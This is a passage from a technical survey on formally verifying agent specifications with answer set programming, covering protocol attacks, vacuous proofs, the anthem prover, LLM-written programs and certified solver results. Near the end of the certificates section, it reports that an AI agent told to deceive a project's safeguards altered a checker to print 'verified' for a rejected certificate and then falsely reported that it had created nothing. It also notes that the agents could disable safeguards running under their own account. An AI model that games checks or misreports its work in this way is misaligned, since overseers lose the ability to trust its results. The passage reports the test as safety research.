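An attack is a run in which an agent wrongly believes that it has confirmed its partner's identity. Another rule derives this belief when an agent has sent and received the right messages in the right order. For the Needham–Schroeder protocol, the solver finds an attack that Gavin Lowe discovered in the 1990s. In this attack, an agent A starts an exchange with an agent I without knowing that I is dishonest.

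| Time | Message | Encrypted for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A sends I its number and its name | I |
| 1 | I sends B the same content, pretending to be A | B |
| 2 | B replies to A with both numbers, and I intercepts the reply | A |
| 3 | I forwards the reply to A | A |
| 4 | A sends B's number to I, believing that it came from I | I |
| 5 | I sends B's number to B, pretending to be A | B |

At time 6, B believes it has been talking to A. The intruder, I, did not need to break the encryption, because A decrypted B's number for it. Putting the sender's name into the second message would prevent the attack, since A would see B's name where it expects I's.

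Delgrande and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier ASP work that searched for a list of attacks specified in advance. Because they specify only the false belief, the solver can also find attacks that nobody listed. One such attack works if the agents forget which exchanges they have started. In another, an honest agent sends its random number to the intruder unencrypted. Both are easy to prevent, but they reveal assumptions about sensible behaviour that the usual three-line description of the protocol leaves out.

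If the solver finds no attack, this proves only that none exists within a limited number of steps and random numbers. Lowe's attack needs six steps and one number per agent, and the solver finds it in less than two seconds. The search takes 13 seconds with six numbers per agent, 51 with nine and 190 with twelve, partly because grounding produces exponentially many rules. The proof also assumes that nobody can break the encryption, and it covers only false beliefs about identity. Checking whether an outsider could infer a secret requires comparing runs.

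### Logics of belief and trust

Researchers have also studied trust with modal logics, which add operators such as "A believes that" to ordinary logic. Delgrande and colleagues name BAN logic, by Burrows, Abadi and Needham, as the first logic designed for verifying protocols. Someone using it writes the messages and assumptions as formulas and derives what each party may believe at the end. One of its rules describes reliance on an authority:

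$$\frac{P \text{ believes } (Q \text{ controls } X) \qquad P \text{ believes } (Q \text{ believes } X)}{P \text{ believes } X}$$

"Q controls X" means that Q is an authority on X. Trust therefore depends on the subject, so P can rely on the bank for account numbers but not for delivery dates. ASTREA gives each source a single trust level, though Watson and De Vos note that this level could depend on the subject too.

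Modal logics are well suited to attitudes about attitudes, such as "Alice believes that Bob trusts Carol about prices", because their rules apply to formulas nested to any depth. In ASP, `believes(b,authenticated(b,a))` is an atom, and it has only the consequences that the engineer writes rules for. A derivation in a modal logic also needs no limit on the number of steps or of random numbers.

ASP is better than ordinary modal logic at drawing conclusions from missing information. Let $B\,t(x)$ mean that the agent believes x is trustworthy. The strict policy admits x if $B\,t(x)$, and the lenient one admits x if $\neg B\neg t(x)$, which means that the agent does not believe x is untrustworthy. From $B\,t(\text{alice})$ and $B\neg t(\text{bob})$ alone, ordinary modal logic cannot derive that the lenient policy admits Carol. Someone has to add $\neg B\neg t(\text{carol})$ as a premise, and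 remove it if the agent later learns that Carol is untrustworthy. In ASP, the lenient policy admits Carol when there is no fact about her, and adding `-trusted(carol).` is enough to exclude her.

The two approaches also differ in what an engineer learns from a failure. If a derivation in BAN logic fails, the protocol may be faulty, or the engineer may have left out an assumption. If an ASP solver finds an attack, it returns the attack's messages in order. Delgrande and colleagues add that BAN logic has several known flaws and that more sophisticated logics have been developed from it.

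### Trusting the wrong party

None of these methods can prove that a trusted party deserves trust. An engineer writes `trusted(alice).` as a fact. If someone steals Alice's account, the proof that the agent accepts only trusted senders remains valid, but the agent follows the thief's instructions. ASTREA's trust levels are also assumptions, as are the premise "Q controls X" in BAN logic and the observations that Son and colleagues use to test a claim. The analysis of the lift assumes that someone has reported its properties correctly, and the analysis of the protocol assumes that A and B have kept their keys secret.

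An engineer can, however, weaken such an assumption to find out how much a safety property depends on it. Delgrande and colleagues' intruder module makes this easy for protocols, because one can give the intruder another agent's key and check whether the protocol still withstands attack.

For the payment agent, suppose that it changes a supplier's account number only if both the supplier and the bank confirm the new one. The following program assumes that someone has proposed a false number, and lets up to k sources confirm it wrongly:

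```
#const k = 1.
source(supplier).  source(bank).
{ wrong(S) : source(S) } k.
stopped :- source(S), not wrong(S).    % one correct source is enough
violation :- not stopped.
:- not violation.
```

With k = 1 there is no answer set, so the agent is safe even if either source alone is dishonest or mistaken. With k = 2 the solver returns the case in which both are wrong. The engineer therefore only has to assume that the bank and the supplier are not both wrong, instead of assuming that a particular one is reliable. That assumption could fail if, for example, both take the new number from the same forged email.

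## Whether the specification says what was meant

If an engineer's rules do not describe the intended agent, even a perfect solver can prove a worthless result. Suppose an engineer wants to state that the payment agent never loses a payment, and adds this constraint to the original, faulty specification:

```
:- step(T), not holds(queued,T), not holds(paid,T).
```

The constraint requires the payment to be either in the queue or paid at every step. Every fluent is false at time 0, so the payment is neither, and no answer set remains. The solver now finds no unapproved payment within four steps, although the agent has the same fault as before. It would also "prove" that the agent never approves anything, which is false in every run of the original specification. Such proofs are vacuous, because every safety property holds when there are no runs that could violate it.

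### Two tests for vacuous proofs

The first test, as with the invoice program earlier, is to remove the line that requires a violation and check whether the program still has answer sets. If it has none, the specification contradicts itself or allows no run of that length.

The second test is to ask for a run in which the relevant action occurs:

```
reached :- occurs(pay,T).
:- not reached.
```

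A specification can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose the engineer mistypes the precondition of `pay` as `holds(queue,T)`, using the name of the action instead of the fluent `queued`. The line is valid ASP, but no rule makes `holds(queue,T)` true, so the agent can never pay. The table shows what a solver finds for different versions of the specification with four steps.

| Specification | Runs | Runs with a payment | Violating runs |
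|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 7 | 1 |
| Original, with the constraint on lost payments | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, with `queue` typed for `queued` | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, without the action "revoke" | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Repaired | 23 | 6 | 0 |

Four of the five versions have no violating run, but only the repaired agent should pass. The two tests detect the contradictory constraint and the typing error.

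For a conditional property, such as "if a supplier is blocked, the agent does not pay", the engineer should also ask for a run in which the condition is true. A liveness property with a fairness assumption needs a run that satisfies the assumption, because if no run does, every liveness property is true under that assumption.

### Omitted actions and facts assumed to be false

The version without "revoke" passes both tests and even the induction check, because without that action a queued payment always remains approved. The engineer would have a valid proof for runs of any length, but it would apply to an agent whose manager can never withdraw approval.

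Someone who knows the real agent can list short runs that should be possible, such as "approve, queue, revoke". The engineer adds constraints requiring those actions, and if the program then has no answer set, something in it is missing or too strict. Runs that should be impossible can be tested the same way, and an answer set for one of them means the rules are too loose. Neither list helps with an action that nobody thought of.

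Wrong assumptions about the initial state are just as easy to miss. The payment program makes every fluent false at time 0, but a real agent might restart after a crash with an old payment still in its queue. To cover this, the engineer can let the solver choose the initial state, as in the induction check. Even the repaired agent then has two violating one-step runs, the same two that the induction check returned as spurious. They are real faults if the agent can restart with an unapproved payment in its queue.

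Default negation can hide a similar assumption. Under the rule `payable(I) :- invoice(I), not disputed(I).`, a disputed invoice counts as undisputed if the dispute database was offline. Adding `{ disputed(I) } :- invoice(I).` makes the solver consider every possible set of disputes. If a property holds only without this line, it depends on the list of disputes being complete.

### Finding the rules responsible

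When a specification has no answer set, the solver does not show which rules cause this. A minimal unsatisfiable subset narrows the search. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, define it for a program and a chosen set of atoms, each of which the program may make true or false. A subset of these atoms is unsatisfiable if requiring all of them to be true leaves no answer set, and minimal if no smaller subset of it is unsatisfiable.

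To apply this to rules, the engineer gives each suspect rule an atom that switches it on. The following lines replace the corresponding rules of the payment program, and the definition of `violation` stays as it was:

```
{ on(start); on(approval); on(lost); on(query) }.
1 { holds(F,0); -holds(F,0) } 1 :- fluent(F).

:- on(start),    holds(F,0).
:- on(approval), occurs(queue,T), not holds(approved,T).
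:- on(lost),     step(T), not holds(queued,T), not holds(paid,T).
:- on(query),    not violation.
```

The switches control only constraints. This matters because switching off a constraint can add answer sets but never remove them, whereas removing an ordinary rule from an ASP program can do either. The engineer can therefore start with all four switches on and try turning them off one at a time, leaving each one off if there is still no answer set and turning it back on otherwise. The switches still on at the end form a minimal unsatisfiable subset.

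For the original agent with four steps, the only such subset is {start, lost}. The rule about the initial state and the constraint on lost payments contradict each other, and the other two are not involved in the contradiction. The method does not show which of the two is wrong. Here the constraint is wrong, because it should apply only after a payment has entered the queue.

The repaired agent has a second minimal subset, {start, approval, query}. This subset indicates a genuine proof because it includes the `query` switch, which requires a violation. It also shows two of the proof's assumptions, that the agent starts with an empty queue and that it queues only approved payments. A subset without `query` always indicates a vacuous proof, because the contradiction arises whatever property the engineer is checking.

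Fionda and colleagues use such subsets to explain why a particular run breaks a rule. In their example, a delivery agent must eventually serve every request, and must charge immediately after its battery runs low. One run lasts two moments, with a request at both, a low battery at the second, and no delivery or charging. The low battery alone guarantees a violation, because the run ends before the agent can charge.

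They also compute minimal changes that would make the run compliant. One such change adds a delivery at the first moment and removes the request and the low battery from the second. A change is minimal if no part of it would be enough on its own, so a different change can still be smaller. For example, adding a delivery at the second moment and removing the low battery also works, and takes two alterations instead of three.

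### Proving that a program matches a formula

The tests so far check a specification through its answer sets for a fixed number of steps and objects. An engineer can also state the intended meaning in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", and prove that the program agrees with it for inputs of any size. *Tools and Methodologies for Verifying Answer Set Programs* (Hansen, 2022) explains that this is hard with the usual definition of answer sets, which relies on grounding and so applies to a program together with a particular input. The definition also does not define what part of a program means on its own.

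The proof assistant anthem avoids grounding by translating the program into formulas. Consider two rules:

```
payable(I) :- invoice(I), not disputed(I).
payable(I) :- urgent(I).
```

Read as implications, they give sufficient conditions for an invoice to be payable. An answer set also requires every fact to have support, so an invoice is payable only if one of the rules applies. A transformation called completion combines both requirements:

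$$\forall I\,\big(payable(I) \leftrightarrow (invoice(I)\wedge\neg disputed(I)) \vee urgent(I)\big).$$

Anthem passes the completed formulas to Vampire, an automated theorem prover, which tries to derive the desired property from them. Suppose the property is that no disputed invoice is payable. Vampire could derive this from the first rule alone, for any number of invoices. It could not do so with both rules, because an urgent invoice may be disputed. Arithmetic complicates the translation, because the ASP term `1..3` has three values and `1/0` has none, while a term in first-order logic always has exactly one.

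Completion is exact for "tight" programs, in which no predicate depends on itself through a chain of rules without `not`. The rule `p :- p.` is not tight, and its completion, p ↔ p, wrongly allows p to be true. Inertia rules are not tight either, since `holds` at one time depends on `holds` at the previous time. They are harmless because time only moves forward, and researchers call such programs "locally tight". Fandinno, Hansen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthem 2.0* that no effective procedure for checking local tightness exists yet, so the user has to prove it by hand and then switch off anthem's check.

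A mistake in this hand proof does little harm if the goal is to show that a program has a safety property. Every answer set satisfies the completion, even if the program is not tight, so anything that follows from the completion is true of every answer set. But the mistake could make two different programs look equivalent. The programs `p :- p.` and `{p}.` have equivalent completions, but the second has an additional answer set, {p}.

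Anthem can check that a program satisfies its specification and that the specification describes the program's output completely. Fandinno and colleagues illustrate this with the exact cover problem, in which a program has to choose some of several given sets so that every element belongs to exactly one chosen set. Their specification has three requirements: the program chooses only existing sets, the chosen sets cover every element, and they do not overlap. Both checks succeed for this specification. If one removes a requirement, anthem can still prove that the program satisfies the other two, but the proof of completeness fails. The first check is enough for a safety property. The second can alert an engineer to a requirement that someone forgot to write down.

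Harder proofs need help from the user, who can supply intermediate claims for Vampire to prove first. The table shows times on eight processor cores, with a limit of five minutes.

| Task | Without help | With intermediate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring program against its specification | 0.12 s | |
| Two programs for finding prime numbers | 0.54 s | |
| A prime number program and a version using square roots | No proof | 29.47 s |
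| Two programs with different inertia rules | No proof | 7.88 s |

The task with inertia rules is the closest to an agent specification. Its programs describe people moving between rooms, and anthem proved that the programs agree for any number of steps. The proof needed one additional claim, that anything located somewhere is a person, which anthem proved by induction on time.

Potassco, the project behind clingo, stresses in anthem's manual that a failed proof does not show that the program is wrong. The prover may only have run out of time or lacked a useful intermediate claim. When a property is false, an ASP solver is more helpful because it can return a counterexample, which for the two invoice rules would be a disputed, urgent invoice. A proof in anthem can also be vacuous, because anything follows from contradictory assumptions about the input. The user can test for this by trying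 to prove a plain falsehood from the assumptions.

### What anthem covers, and proofs in modules

*Verifying Tight Logic Programs with anthem and Vampire* (2020) describes the first version of anthem, which compared programs with first-order specifications. The 2025 version can also compare two programs, and can prove that replacing some rules with others never changes the answer sets of any program that contains them. With such a proof, an engineer can rewrite rules for speed without repeating the safety proofs.

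Anthem accepts ordinary rules, simple choice rules and constraints, with integer arithmetic. It does not accept the payment program as written, because that program uses classical negation and a choice rule with numerical limits. The engineer would have to replace `-holds` with a separate predicate and express "exactly one action" through constraints. According to the manual, Anthem also does not allow recursion among auxiliary predicates, so `holds` would have to be part of the program's output.

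Counts and sums, which ASP programs often use, are also missing. Hansen's *Formal Verification of Answer Set Programs Containing Advanced Language Constructs* describes an unpublished prototype for conditional literals, which can express conditions such as "the person is in none of the rooms" within a single rule. It leaves counts and sums for later work because Vampire has built-in arithmetic but no built-in theory of sets.

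People can still prove such programs correct by hand. Hansen summarises a method that Pedro Cabalar, Jorge Fandinno and Yuliya Lierler proposed in 2020. They divide a program into modules and use an operator called SM to turn each module into a logical formula. In this formula, the predicates that the module defines are true only where its rules support them, while the predicates it receives as input can have any values. Each module therefore has its own meaning, and one can prove that it does its job without knowing the rest of the program.

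Cabalar, Fandinno and Lierler demonstrated the method on a program that finds a round trip visiting every point of a network once. Hansen and colleagues then turned this into a travelling salesman program by limiting the trip's total length. They reused the existing proof and had to prove only the new constraint correct. For the payment agent, one module could describe the effects of actions and another the violation. A proof about the actions module would remain valid when the engineer checks a different property.

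### Specifications written by language models

Language models can write ASP programs from English descriptions, and do so much better when they can run a solver. *ASP-Bench* (Szeider, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT-3.5, without a solver, wrote faulty programs for 17 of 21 graph problems. Szeider's own benchmark has 64 problems, each in an easy and a hard version. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, wrote programs, ran them in clingo and revised them. It solved every easy problem in each of two runs and every hard problem in each of three. The hard problems took between 3.7 and 26 executions on average. Szeider created the problems and their tests with the help of the same model, so the tests and the agent's programs may reflect some of the same misunderstandings.

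Other problems have been harder. In *ALM–ASP*, Rodriguez Reiners, Tarzariol and colleagues gave GPT-5 two roles: a Modeler that writes the program and a Validator that compares it with the description and requests changes. They compared this system with CP-Agent, a single agent that also revises its programs using clingo, and with models that wrote the program in one attempt. ALM–ASP solved all ten of the problems that had taken CP-Agent the most steps in an earlier test, and CP-Agent solved nine. The table shows how many instances each solved in three programming contests designed for human experts.

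| Contest | ALM–ASP | CP-Agent | GPT-5, one attempt | gpt-oss:120b, one attempt | Best human team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, 50 instances | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| 2022, 50 instances | 40 | 38 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| 2023, 25 instances | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The human teams had 24 hours in 2021, 12 in 2022 and only two in 2023, which helps explain why they lost their lead.

Rodriguez Reiners and colleagues give an example of a fault that a Validator can catch. A program for colouring a map has a rule allowing *at most* one colour per region where the description requires exactly one. The program runs without an error, but a solution may leave regions uncoloured. They point out that the Validator does not guarantee correctness. It is also a language model and can misread the description in the same way as the Modeler.

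How well a model reads ASP also matters if an engineer wants it to review a specification. In *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?*, Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on ASPBench, which is unrelated to Szeider's benchmark. The models had to decide whether a fact is true, false or unknown in a program's only answer set, decide whether a given set is an answer set, and compute an answer set. The first two score columns give F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The last two give the share of correct answers.

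| Model | Status of a fact | Checking an answer set | Computing one | Computing one, real-world programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-r1 | 0.976 | 0.873 | 0.817 | 0.149 |
| o3-mini | 0.982 | 0.859 | 0.600 | 0.264 |
| o4-mini | 0.972 | 0.800 | 0.645 | 0.239 |
| gpt-4o | 0.563 | 0.519 | 0.083 | 0.028 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.672 | 0.645 | 0.240 | 0.086 |

The language models were poor at noticing omissions. When Ren and colleagues deleted one fact from a correct answer set, the models misjudged the result 39 per cent of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but a solver can compute answer sets reliably, so an engineer has no reason to trust a model's reading of a program over the solver's output.

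### What a passing test leaves unchecked

Szeider's tests check the solution a program returns, which is appropriate if the user wants a timetable or a plan. A safety proof depends on *all* the answer sets, so a program can pass these tests and still be useless for a proof.

One of Szeider's puzzles has three people who each either always tell the truth (knights) or always lie (knaves). Alice claims that Bob is a knave, Bob claims that Alice and Charlie are of the same type, and Charlie claims that Alice is a knight. The published program has one answer set, in which only Bob is a knight. If a model omitted the last constraint, `:- knave(charlie), knight(alice).`, the program would have a second answer set, in which only Alice is a knight. It would still pass the test whenever the solver returned the answer set with Bob as the knight.

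In a safety check, surplus answer sets are often easy to notice because they can produce counterexamples that the real agent could never carry out. Missing answer sets are more dangerous. Without "revoke", the payment specification would still pass a test for a valid plan to pay an approved invoice, since "approve, queue, pay" is such a plan, but the safety check would miss the agent's only four-step violation.

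A better test compares complete sets of runs. An engineer can write a small reference specification independently, list the runs of both programs for a few steps, and examine every run that appears in only one list. Comparing the original payment specification with the version without "revoke" over four steps would produce 11 such runs, all containing the forgotten action. If both programs use only the language that anthem supports, a proof of equivalence could extend the comparison to any number of steps. The comparison cannot reveal an action missing from both programs, and such an omission is more likely if the same person or model wrote both from the same description.

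## Whether the solver's answer can be trusted

Even if the specification is right, a safety proof depends on the solver being correct. When clingo searches the original payment agent for a violation in four steps, it returns "approve, queue, revoke, pay", and an engineer can follow these actions through the rules to confirm the result. When it searches the repaired agent over ten steps, it reports only that the program is unsatisfiable, meaning it has no answer set. The output would be the same if a bug had made the solver overlook a violating run, so an engineer can't confirm this result from the output alone.

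*ASP-QRAT* (Chew, de Colnet and Szeider, 2024) compares the complexity of checking a proposed answer set with that of deciding that none exists. For programs without "or" in rule heads, a computer can check an answer set in polynomial time, but deciding that none exists is coNP-complete. With "or" in rule heads, as in the saturation technique, both tasks move up a level in the polynomial hierarchy, so even an answer set can be hard to check.

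A certificate removes the need to trust the solver because it records the solver's reasoning in a form that a separate, much smaller program can check. If the check succeeds and the checker is correct, the result is right even if the solver has bugs.

### A refutation step by step

A certificate that a program has no answer set is a list of clauses, each stating that at least one of several conditions is true. Every clause must follow from the program or from earlier clauses in a way that is easy to check. The last clause is the empty clause, which contains no conditions and so can never be true. If it follows from the other clauses, those clauses contradict each other.

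Take the two services that vouch for each other, and suppose an engineer wants to prove that the agent trusts neither. The program therefore requires trust in at least one of them:

```
trusted(a) :- trusted(b).
trusted(b) :- trusted(a).
:- not trusted(a), not trusted(b).
```

This program has no answer set, and six steps prove it:

| Step | Clause | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `trusted(a)` or not `trusted(b)` | First rule |
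| 2 | `trusted(b)` or not `trusted(a)` | Second rule |
| 3 | `trusted(a)` or `trusted(b)` | Constraint |
| 4 | `trusted(a)` | Follows from clauses 3 and 1 |
| 5 | not `trusted(a)` | The two facts support only each other |
| 6 | Empty clause | Clauses 4 and 5 contradict each other |

To check step 4, the checker assumes the opposite, that `trusted(a)` is false. Clause 3 then has only one condition left, so `trusted(b)` must be true. But this makes both conditions in clause 1 false, which is a contradiction, so `trusted(a)` must be true. This check is called reverse unit propagation (RUP). It requires no guessing, because each value the checker derives comes from a clause with only one condition left.

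Clauses 1 to 4 alone are consistent, since all four are true if the agent trusts both services. Step 5 rules out this case using an unfounded set, a loop of facts that support only each other. A fact in a loop can be true only if some rule supports the loop without relying on any fact in it. Here there is no such rule, so `trusted(a)` is false. If the program also contained `trusted(a) :- audited(a).`, step 5 would give the weaker clause "not `trusted(a)`, or `audited(a)`", and the certificate would also have to prove that `audited(a)` is false.

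### ASP-DRUPE and ASP-QRAT

In *Inconsistency Proofs for ASP*, Alviano, Dodaro and colleagues (2019) introduced ASP-DRUPE, a certificate format with steps like these. They adapted it from formats for satisfiability solvers and knew of no earlier certificate format for ASP solvers. An engineer could instead translate the ASP program into a propositional formula and have a satisfiability solver certify the result, but Alviano and colleagues expected this to be inefficient, and it would not show whether the ASP solver itself had reasoned correctly.

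With ASP-DRUPE, the solver writes its certificate as it works. It records a RUP step whenever it learns a clause from a contradiction, and it also records each unfounded set it finds. Other steps delete clauses that the solver no longer needs or introduce abbreviations for combinations of conditions. Alviano and colleagues prove that a program has an ASP-DRUPE certificate if and only if it has no answer set, and that the time needed to check a certificate grows at most polynomially with its length.

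However, the certificate can be very long. *Extended ASP tableaux and rule redundancy in normal logic programs* (2008) points out that short proofs may not exist if the proof system is too weak.

Alviano and colleagues left out one kind of step that satisfiability solvers use, the resolution asymmetric tautology (RAT). A RAT step may add a clause that does not follow from the others, as long as the clauses still have a solution afterwards. In ASP, this can let a certificate reach a contradiction even though the program has an answer set. For example, the two vouching rules without the constraint have exactly one answer set, which is empty. Suppose a certificate deletes clause 2. No remaining clause contains "not `trusted(a)`", so making `trusted(a)` true cannot violate any of them, and a RAT step may add the clause `trusted(a)`. The unfounded-set step then adds "not `trusted(a)`", which contradicts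 it.

Alviano and colleagues built ASP-DRUPE into the solver wasp, for programs without "or" in the heads of rules. To get a certificate, the user has to switch off wasp's simplifications of the program.

A program can have exponentially many loops, and an ASP-DRUPE certificate may need a separate clause for each loop it uses. Chew and colleagues' ASP-QRAT format addresses this problem by translating the program into a quantified Boolean formula. In effect, the formula is true if there are values for the facts such that every loop has support from outside it. The formula needs only one loop clause per fact, and its size is polynomial in the size of the program.

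Chew and colleagues prove that any ASP-DRUPE certificate can be converted to ASP-QRAT with at most a polynomial increase in length, provided the program has no weight rules. These are rules whose bodies are true when enough of the listed conditions hold, such as approval from two of three managers, and ASP-QRAT does not cover them. Chew and colleagues conjecture that some ASP-QRAT certificates are exponentially shorter than their ASP-DRUPE counterparts. ASP-QRAT can also certify that a program *has* an answer set, which is useful for programs with "or" in their rule heads. They had not yet implemented it in a solver.

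### Certificates from clingo

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports the first large test of certificates from a widely used ASP solver in its default configuration. Philipp had AI agents modify clingo so that it writes a certificate while solving. The certificate format builds on ASP-DRUPE, which Philipp also worked on, and adds steps for weight rules and for proofs that an answer set is optimal. Each RUP step lists the clauses to use, in order, so the checker does not have to search for them.

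The checker works out the starting clauses from the ground program itself, and the certificate cannot supply them, so the certificate must be about the right problem. Philipp gives an example of what can otherwise go wrong. Sundance, a solver for a different kind of logical problem, ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, so it reported a contradiction between a current assumption and a withdrawn one. Its proof was valid, but the problem in the input file had a solution.

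Checkers can have bugs too. Philipp found that a checker for satisfiability proofs in the tool drat-trim accepted an empty clause with no justification. It therefore wrongly confirmed that a formula with a solution had none.

The agents therefore wrote two ASP checkers and proved both correct. They developed the first in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small kernel checks every step of a proof. They wrote the second in Rust and verified it with Verus. It was 30 to 45 times faster than the first on the largest certificate. Verus relies on a solver, z3, so Philipp also had certificates checked for all the answers z3 gave while verifying the checkers.

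The agents tested whether the Isabelle definition of an answer set matches clingo's behaviour on 615 programs with at most four atoms and 343 programs with weights or optimisation. The two matched on every program.

The main test consisted of 16,015 runs of clingo on about 3,400 ground programs, with 100 different combinations of options. In 322 runs, the modified clingo refused to write a certificate because the format did not support the chosen options. The other 15,693 runs had these results:

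| Solver's result | Runs |
|---|---|
| No answer set | 5,874 |
| An answer set | 6,832 |
| An optimal answer set | 2,987 |

Both checkers accepted the certificates from 15,662 of 15,693 runs, and the other 31 runs produced no valid certificate. With clingo's default options, 3,521 of 3,530 runs produced certificates that both checkers accepted. Without an accepted certificate, the engineer has to rely on the solver alone, though its result may still be correct.

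Philipp puts the overhead of writing certificates at about 1.16 times the solving time, which presumably means a run takes 16 per cent longer. Checking the certificate takes additional time.

### A wrong "unsatisfiable" from clasp

Philipp also found a program for which clasp, the solver inside clingo, wrongly reports that there is no answer set:

```
{b; c} :- 1 {not e, b}.
:- not b.
```

The body of the choice rule is true if at least one of `not e` and `b` holds. No rule derives e, so `not e` holds and the choice is available. The second line requires b. The program therefore has two answer sets, {b} and {b, c}, but clasp 3.4 with default options finds neither.

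The error comes from a simplification that removes a fact from the head of a choice rule if the same fact appears in the body. This is harmless for a rule like `{b; c} :- b.`, because b cannot support itself. But in the program above, `not e` is enough to make the body true, so b does not depend on itself. When clasp removes b from the head, no rule can derive b, and the constraint eliminates every candidate answer set.

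The program has the same form as a safety check. If b stood for `violation`, the second line would be the usual requirement that a violation occurs. An engineer would then take the result as proof that the agent is safe, even though the specification has two violating runs.

Most engineers would not have encountered this bug. It occurs only with a choice rule that has at least two facts in its head, one of which also appears in a weighted body. When gringo, the grounder inside clingo, processes such a rule, it adds an auxiliary fact that prevents the error. The bug therefore affects only programs written by hand in clasp's input format or generated by other tools, which could include a translator that turns agent programs directly into this format.

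The same bug can make clasp report the wrong optimum. In one example, clasp reported costs of (1, 2) as optimal when (1, −2) was possible, and found the better solution after Philipp changed an option for translating rules. Rerunning an important check with different options or another solver is an easy way to look for errors, although matching results don't prove that the answer is correct. A separate bug makes clasp print a set that is not an answer set, but only with a non-default preprocessing option. An engineer can detect this error without a certificate by checking the set against the rules.

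Philipp reported the bugs on 18 November 2026 and writes that clasp's maintainers had fixed them within three days.

### How far the evidence goes

Philipp's paper is a preprint by a single author. Its acceptance rate is probably higher than an engineer would get with new programs, because the test programs came from the same benchmark families the agents used during development. At each stage, both checkers had to accept every certificate from a large benchmark set before the agents could continue, so the agents had a chance to fix problems with such programs before the test.

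AI agents, mostly using Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, and no human reviewed them. Philipp argues that this is acceptable because Isabelle and Verus check the proofs, so people only need to review the specifications. For ASP, the specification takes up 150 of the more than 9,000 lines of Isabelle. But the agents also wrote the specifications, and because they all used models from one family, they may have made the same mistakes in both checkers.

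The proofs also did not cover the choice of verdict at first. Philipp made six versions of the checkers that printed the wrong verdict, and Verus accepted all six until the agents extended the proofs. In a later test, Philipp told an AI agent to try to deceive the project's safeguards. The agent changed a function so that a checker could print "verified" for a certificate it had rejected, then reported that it had created nothing. Philipp has since added safeguards that detect this change, but they run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could still disable them.

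### Using certificates in a safety proof

For a bounded check, a certificate replaces trust in clasp with trust in the checker and the tools used to verify that checker. An inductive proof needs two certificates, one for the initial-state check and one for the step check. Neither certificate proves that the two checks together establish the property for runs of any length. That follows from a theorem about the method, and the engineer still has to make sure that the programs for the two checks are the ones the theorem requires.

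Users also have to trust the grounder, because Philipp's certificates refer only to the ground program. If a bug in gringo omitted every instance of "revoke", the original payment agent would pass the four-step check with a valid certificate. Anthem needs no grounding, but its users have to trust its translation and the theorem prover instead.

A certificate can reveal some vacuous proofs, though it cannot show that the specification describes the right agent. An engineer can trace the steps back from the empty clause to find every clause that the contradiction depends on. In the example with the two services, it depends on clause 3, which requires the agent to trust at least one of them. If a safety proof does not depend on the clause that requires a violation, it is vacuous, like a minimal unsatisfiable subset without the `query` switch. A proof that does depend on that clause may still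 be vacuous, because a solver may use the clause even when it could have found a contradiction without it, so the earlier tests are still necessary.

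## Comparing specifications with running agents

A proof about a specification, even a certified one, applies to a deployed agent only if the agent follows the specified rules and its environment behaves as the specification assumes. Engineers can compare the specification with the agent's software, but nobody can describe the environment completely. Some researchers therefore prove properties of the agent's decisions and treat the accuracy of its information as a separate question.

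### What an agent believes and what is true

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, argue that the most important thing to prove about an autonomous system is that it never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. The usual safety property is about the world:

$$\Box\neg bad.$$

They replace it with a property of the agent's beliefs, where B means "the agent believes that":

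$$\Box B\,\neg bad.$$

The formula requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening. This is slightly stronger than Dennis and colleagues' paraphrase, "the agent never believes that something bad happens". An agent with no belief either way satisfies the paraphrase but violates the formula, much as Carol passes the lenient policy but fails the strict one.

One reason for the change is that any model of the real world leaves something out, so a proof that nothing bad happens depends on assumptions that may be hidden deep in the model. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) also compares the agent with a pilot. When authorities certify an aircraft, they usually assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep it safe. If an agent has explicit beliefs and goals, engineers can check that assumption. They can also distinguish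 an agent that knowingly causes danger from one that has wrong information.

However, a proof about an agent's beliefs is of little use if those beliefs are wrong. An agent that ignores its sensors and always believes that nothing bad is happening satisfies □B¬bad, whatever it does. Fisher and colleagues therefore call for a second analysis of how accurate and reliable the agent's beliefs are, which may need quite different techniques.

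For the payment agent, a belief-level proof might establish that it pays only if it believes the payment is approved. A statement about real approval requires an assumption about the agent's information:

$$\Box(pay \rightarrow B\,approved)\ \wedge\ \Box(B\,approved \rightarrow approved)\ \Rightarrow\ \Box(pay \rightarrow approved).$$

The middle assumption rules out only false beliefs that a payment is approved. The agent may still overlook an approval, which delays a payment but doesn't make it unsafe. The conclusion that no money leaves the account without approval also requires that money move only at the moment the agent performs "pay". If a payment service executes the order a day later, this assumption fails, and the manager could withdraw approval in the meantime.

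A short program shows the difference between the two kinds of safety:

```
#const n = 2.
step(0..n-1).
approved(0).  believed(0).

{ revoke(T) } :- step(T).               % the manager may withdraw approval
{ told(T) }   :- revoke(T).             % the agent may or may not learn of it
{ pay(T) }    :- step(T), believed(T).  % the agent acts on its belief

approved(T+1) :- approved(T), step(T), not revoke(T).
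believed(T+1) :- believed(T), step(T), not told(T).

bad_choice  :- pay(T), not believed(T).
bad_outcome :- pay(T), not approved(T).
```

With the constraint `:- not bad_choice.` there is no answer set, but with `:- not bad_outcome.` instead, the solver returns six runs. In each, the manager withdraws approval at time 0, the agent doesn't learn of it, and the agent pays at time 1. Adding `:- revoke(T), not told(T).`, which states that every withdrawal reaches the agent at once, eliminates all six. The world-level proof depends on that line, so someone has to check whether the messaging system really works this way.

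### Robots searching for survivors

One of the case studies by Fisher and colleagues is about a robot that searches an area for survivors after an earthquake. They proved that the robot believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty:

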